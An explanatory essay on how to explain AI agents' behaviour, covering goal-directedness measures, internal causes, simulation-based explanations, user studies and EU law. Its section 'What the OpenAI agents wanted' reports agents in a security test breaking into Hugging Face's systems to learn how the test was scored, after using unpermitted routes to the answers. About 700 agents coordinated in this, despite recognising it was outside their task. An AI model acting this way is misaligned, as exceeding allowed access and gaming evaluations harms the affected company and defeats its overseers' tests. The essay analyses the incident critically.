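One answer can be right while another is wrong. If the dog had already run off, braking prevented nothing, but the other three answers could still be correct. In the real case of the Sokoban network, the penalty for each step may explain why training produced a preference for short routes, but the network itself did not compare route lengths.

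The answer people need depends on what they have to do with it. An engineer repairing the robot needs the mechanism, while the dog's owner may only want to know whether braking prevented an accident. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, argue that transparency therefore depends on people's roles as well as on the system. They call a system transparent to people in a given role to the degree that its structure can settle the questions they legitimately need answered. A record of every score and weight could make the robot transparent to the engineer without answering the owner's question.

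### Purpose as a description that predicts

People often explain behaviour by its purpose without knowing the mechanism. A pedestrian who thinks the robot "wants to get past the van" can predict where it will go next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. In his view, we are justified in saying that a system wants something if saying so helps us predict what it does.

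MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. They measure how strongly this behaviour points to the cheese as a goal in four steps:

1. Write the supposed goal as a utility $U$, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
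2. Work out what to expect from a mouse with this goal at every level of skill. For each level, assume the most random behaviour that still achieves that much utility on average. In situation $s$, such a mouse takes option $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more skill.

3. Find the $\beta$ that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8 for moving towards the cheese.
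4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess among the $n$ options:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\ln\tfrac{1}{n}\Big].$$

For this mouse, the result is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score measures evidence, so it adds up over decisions, and ten choices by the first mouse would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over random movement by about seven to one.

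Doubling the utility does not change the score, because halving $\beta$ gives the same predictions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since $\beta$ can be negative. The score therefore measures how closely the behaviour depends on the cheese, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, so moving randomly gets it there as well as anything else would. But if every option has the same expected utility, the measure gives zero, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may answer the example, depending on how one models the mouse's choices.

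Another difficulty is that a mouse may want the cheese but miss it because it navigates badly. A method by Everitt and others deals with this by first measuring an agent's abilities and then comparing its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For a robot, "avoid dogs", "avoid anything that moves at knee height" and "stop beside a van if something has just gone behind it" might all predict the same braking in every drive its makers have recorded, in which case the three goals would get the same score.

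A defender of Dennett's view can reply that further tests, such as rolling a plastic bag past the van, will separate these goals. If no possible test separates two goals, the defender can say there is no fact left to disagree about. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the robot's purpose depend on which tests someone has run, and the makers mostly want to know about situations they haven't tried.

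The measure also treats everything outside the agent as a random environment. If two mice watch each other while racing for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Predicting their behaviour then requires game theory, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

### Reasons as causes inside the agent

The robot might represent the dog and predict a collision, yet brake only because the van was close. The explanation "It braked to avoid the dog" would then be consistent with what the robot did and what it represented, but it would be false. This is an argument for the view that a reason must be a state inside the agent that causes the action. Rajcic and Søgaard associate this view with the philosopher Donald Davidson and think it underlies attempts to find goals in a network's internal values.

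One objection is that a goal need not be fully inside the agent. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may find cheese every time without representing cheese. In real mice, El-Gaby and others found brain activity that tracks progress through a task rather than the goal itself.

These examples are less of a problem if we keep the four questions apart. Finding cheese is the outcome of the mouse's behaviour and may be why it learned to behave that way. But the reason the mouse itself represents is that something yellow is over there. Someone who calls cheese the mouse's own reason has answered the wrong question, but that doesn't mean the mouse has no reason.

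Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that agents can pursue the same goal with quite different internals. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals.

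That conclusion goes too far. The networks only sort data points, so they don't pursue goals, and running each one on a few examples from both tasks would probably show which task it had learned. The experiment does suggest that a goal detector trained on some networks may fail on others, but researchers can still study one agent at a time, as they did with the maze network and its two partly separate goals.

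A more serious difficulty is that we can describe what the network represents too finely or too coarsely, just as we can with a goal. The part of the memory that causes the braking might stand for a dog or for anything that moves at knee height.

Even so, internal evidence can separate explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose two robots brake at the same moments in every recorded drive. One remembers the dog, while the other stops beside any white van, and in the recordings dogs always disappeared behind white vans. A measure computed from these drives would assign both robots the same purpose, but patching their memories could reveal the difference before either encountered a white van without a dog. A description of a robot's purpose may be enough to predict its behaviour on familiar streets, but its makers also need internal evidence to claim that it braked *because of*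 the dog.

### Explanations from simulated alternatives

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, generate explanations of both mechanism and purpose by simulating what else could have happened. Their method, CEMA, answers a passenger's questions about a self-driving car:

1. It goes back to a moment before the action in question.
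2. It simulates 100 ways the scene could continue, with other vehicles behaving differently from run to run, and notes whether the car takes the action in each.
3. To find the purpose, it compares the runs with and without the action. For each kind of reward $r_c$, such as travel time or collisions, it computes $\Delta_c=\mathbb{E}[r_c\mid\text{action}]-\mathbb{E}[r_c\mid\text{no action}]$ and ranks the differences by size.
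4. To find the mechanism, it fits a simple formula that predicts from the other vehicles' behaviour whether the car takes the action. The behaviours with the largest weights count as the main causes.

In one scene, the car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down. When the passenger asks why, CEMA's explanation is that this will decrease the time to the goal. When the passenger asks why changing lanes is faster, the explanation is that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating. "Mechanism" here means the events on the road that influenced the choice, not the computation inside the car.

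CEMA's answers agreed with explanations that experts had written for the same four driving scenes. It still found the main causes when the researchers expanded one scene to 20 vehicles, with 180 features to choose from. It doesn't need a fixed model of causes and effects, unlike an earlier method by Madumal and others, which Gyevnar and colleagues describe as the first causal approach to explaining reinforcement learning.

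The comparisons measure only correlation. In the third step, the simulated car chooses its own action instead of having one assigned at random, although Gyevnar and colleagues liken the step to a randomised trial. If the car changes lanes mainly when traffic ahead is slow, the runs with a lane change could take longer on average even if changing lanes saved time in every one of them. The ranking of purposes also depends on how the designer weighs a second of delay against a collision.

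The car's planner searches through possible futures and compares their rewards, so "to save time" refers to something it computes. For a neural policy, the same method would show which outcomes an action tends to promote. The simulations would not be evidence that the agent had represented time at all, even though "to save time" would sound like its own reason.

### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

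Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words, then had another 200 people rate the best of these explanations alongside CEMA's on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, which could be due to chance. When the researchers did not mark which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

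The researchers also measured trust in self-driving cars, asking half the participants before they saw any explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but statistically significant difference. That group had read both kinds of explanation, so the difference can't be credited to CEMA alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations higher also trusted the cars more, but people who already trust self-driving cars may like the explanations better.

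Participants did not have to predict what the car would do next, so none of this shows that they understood it better. A clear and convincing explanation can still be wrong, and it leaves the passenger worse off if it raises their trust in a car that is about to make a mistake.

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to find situations where a game-playing network is close to switching between actions, recorded what the network did there, and fitted a decision tree to the results. They then showed the tree and some situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and asked them to predict which action the tree would choose. They measured accuracy, response time and, after four trials, trust in the tree.

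A correct answer in this study means that the participant followed the tree, not that they predicted what the network would do. The tree's tests have the form "feature 12 is at most 14173.283", and the features have no meaning in the game, so a participant can get every answer right by comparing numbers. Qian and colleagues found that a similar tree in another game chose the same action as the network in only 54.7 percent of situations, so someone who read that tree perfectly would be wrong about the network almost half the time. This study also used only one tree in one game, so it can't show whether people understand an agent better with a tree than without one.

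*xSRL*, by Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of an agent's whole policy. The single-decision explanations estimated an action's future reward and its risk of breaking a safety rule. The policy explanations were abstracted policy graphs, which show what usually follows each action. The researchers tested nine combinations of explanations and safety measures on agents under attack, and people answered questions about the agents' behaviour more accurately with the graphs.

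Shefin and colleagues' own method, which adds the two estimates to the graph, did about as well as an earlier version without them, so the extra information did not noticeably improve people's understanding. They argue that it still helps developers find and repair faults. In another task, participants had to pick the safer of two agents, which is closer to a decision an operator might face.

The graphs also label actions as motivated by the task or by safety. These labels come from separate networks trained to estimate an existing agent's rewards and risks without using its internals. The labels can show that braking was the safer choice, but not that the agent braked for that reason. The risk estimates were also off by up to a third.

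To measure understanding, a study should ask people to predict the agent's own actions in new situations, and compare them with a group that received no explanation. Overall accuracy can mislead. If the delivery robot goes on in 90 percent of situations, someone who always guesses "it goes on" is right 90 percent of the time without understanding anything. The study should therefore check whether explanations help people predict the other 10 percent. It would also help to give a third group plausible but false explanations. If their trust rises just as much, trust ratings are weak evidence that an explanation is true.

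### What the OpenAI agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The investigators, from two nonprofits that study AI safety, had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

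The best argument for this conclusion is that many of the agents already had a way to produce the correct answers. Their tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they had found another, but they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for using it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Because the agents believed it had, more answers would have been of little use to them, while information about the scoring could have helped a great deal.

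Their actions fit this account. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to send the others information about the scoring program. The agents also seemed to assume that the program would not read their reasoning, and they showed no interest in manipulating it, which makes it less likely that they wrote their reasoning for show. The reasoning could still misdescribe what produced their actions, as the written reasoning of robot models sometimes does.

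The finding describes the joint project better than it describes each agent. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. METR reports that they recognised the activity as outside their task, but thought it would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Many of them may have joined to help the others, whatever the others wanted. An agent that did want to understand the scoring presumably wanted this in order to pass the test, so which goal to name is partly the investigator's choice.

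Another weakness is that the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were far too long for people to read in full. That model had itself made up about 5 percent of the agents involved, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR's chief scientist called its analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Accepting agents' accounts of themselves too easily is a particular problem when trying to determine their motives. The investigators checked what they could by hand but expect that some errors remain.

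METR also could not test the motive by experiment, because about 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had deactivated. With access to the model, one could tell new copies in a sealed simulation exactly how the test is scored and see whether they still look for that information. If they didn't, this would be good evidence that the agents' goal had been to get the information.

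OpenAI's terms for the investigation excluded the question of how training produced this behaviour. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, which could explain why so many joined in, but nobody could follow this up. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access would let them study both the motive and its origin. For now, there is good evidence that the search for information about the scoring explains what the agents did as a group, but weaker evidence about any single agent's reason.

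### Records and explanations in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats keeping a record and giving an explanation as separate obligations. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company could keep a complete log and still be unable to tell a rejected job applicant why she was rejected. Brännström and colleagues suggest that an explanation is meaningful if it settles the questions the person legitimately needs answered, though they don't offer this as a legal interpretation. Neither article requires an account of what the system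 itself represented as its reason. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including record-keeping, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 also depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.
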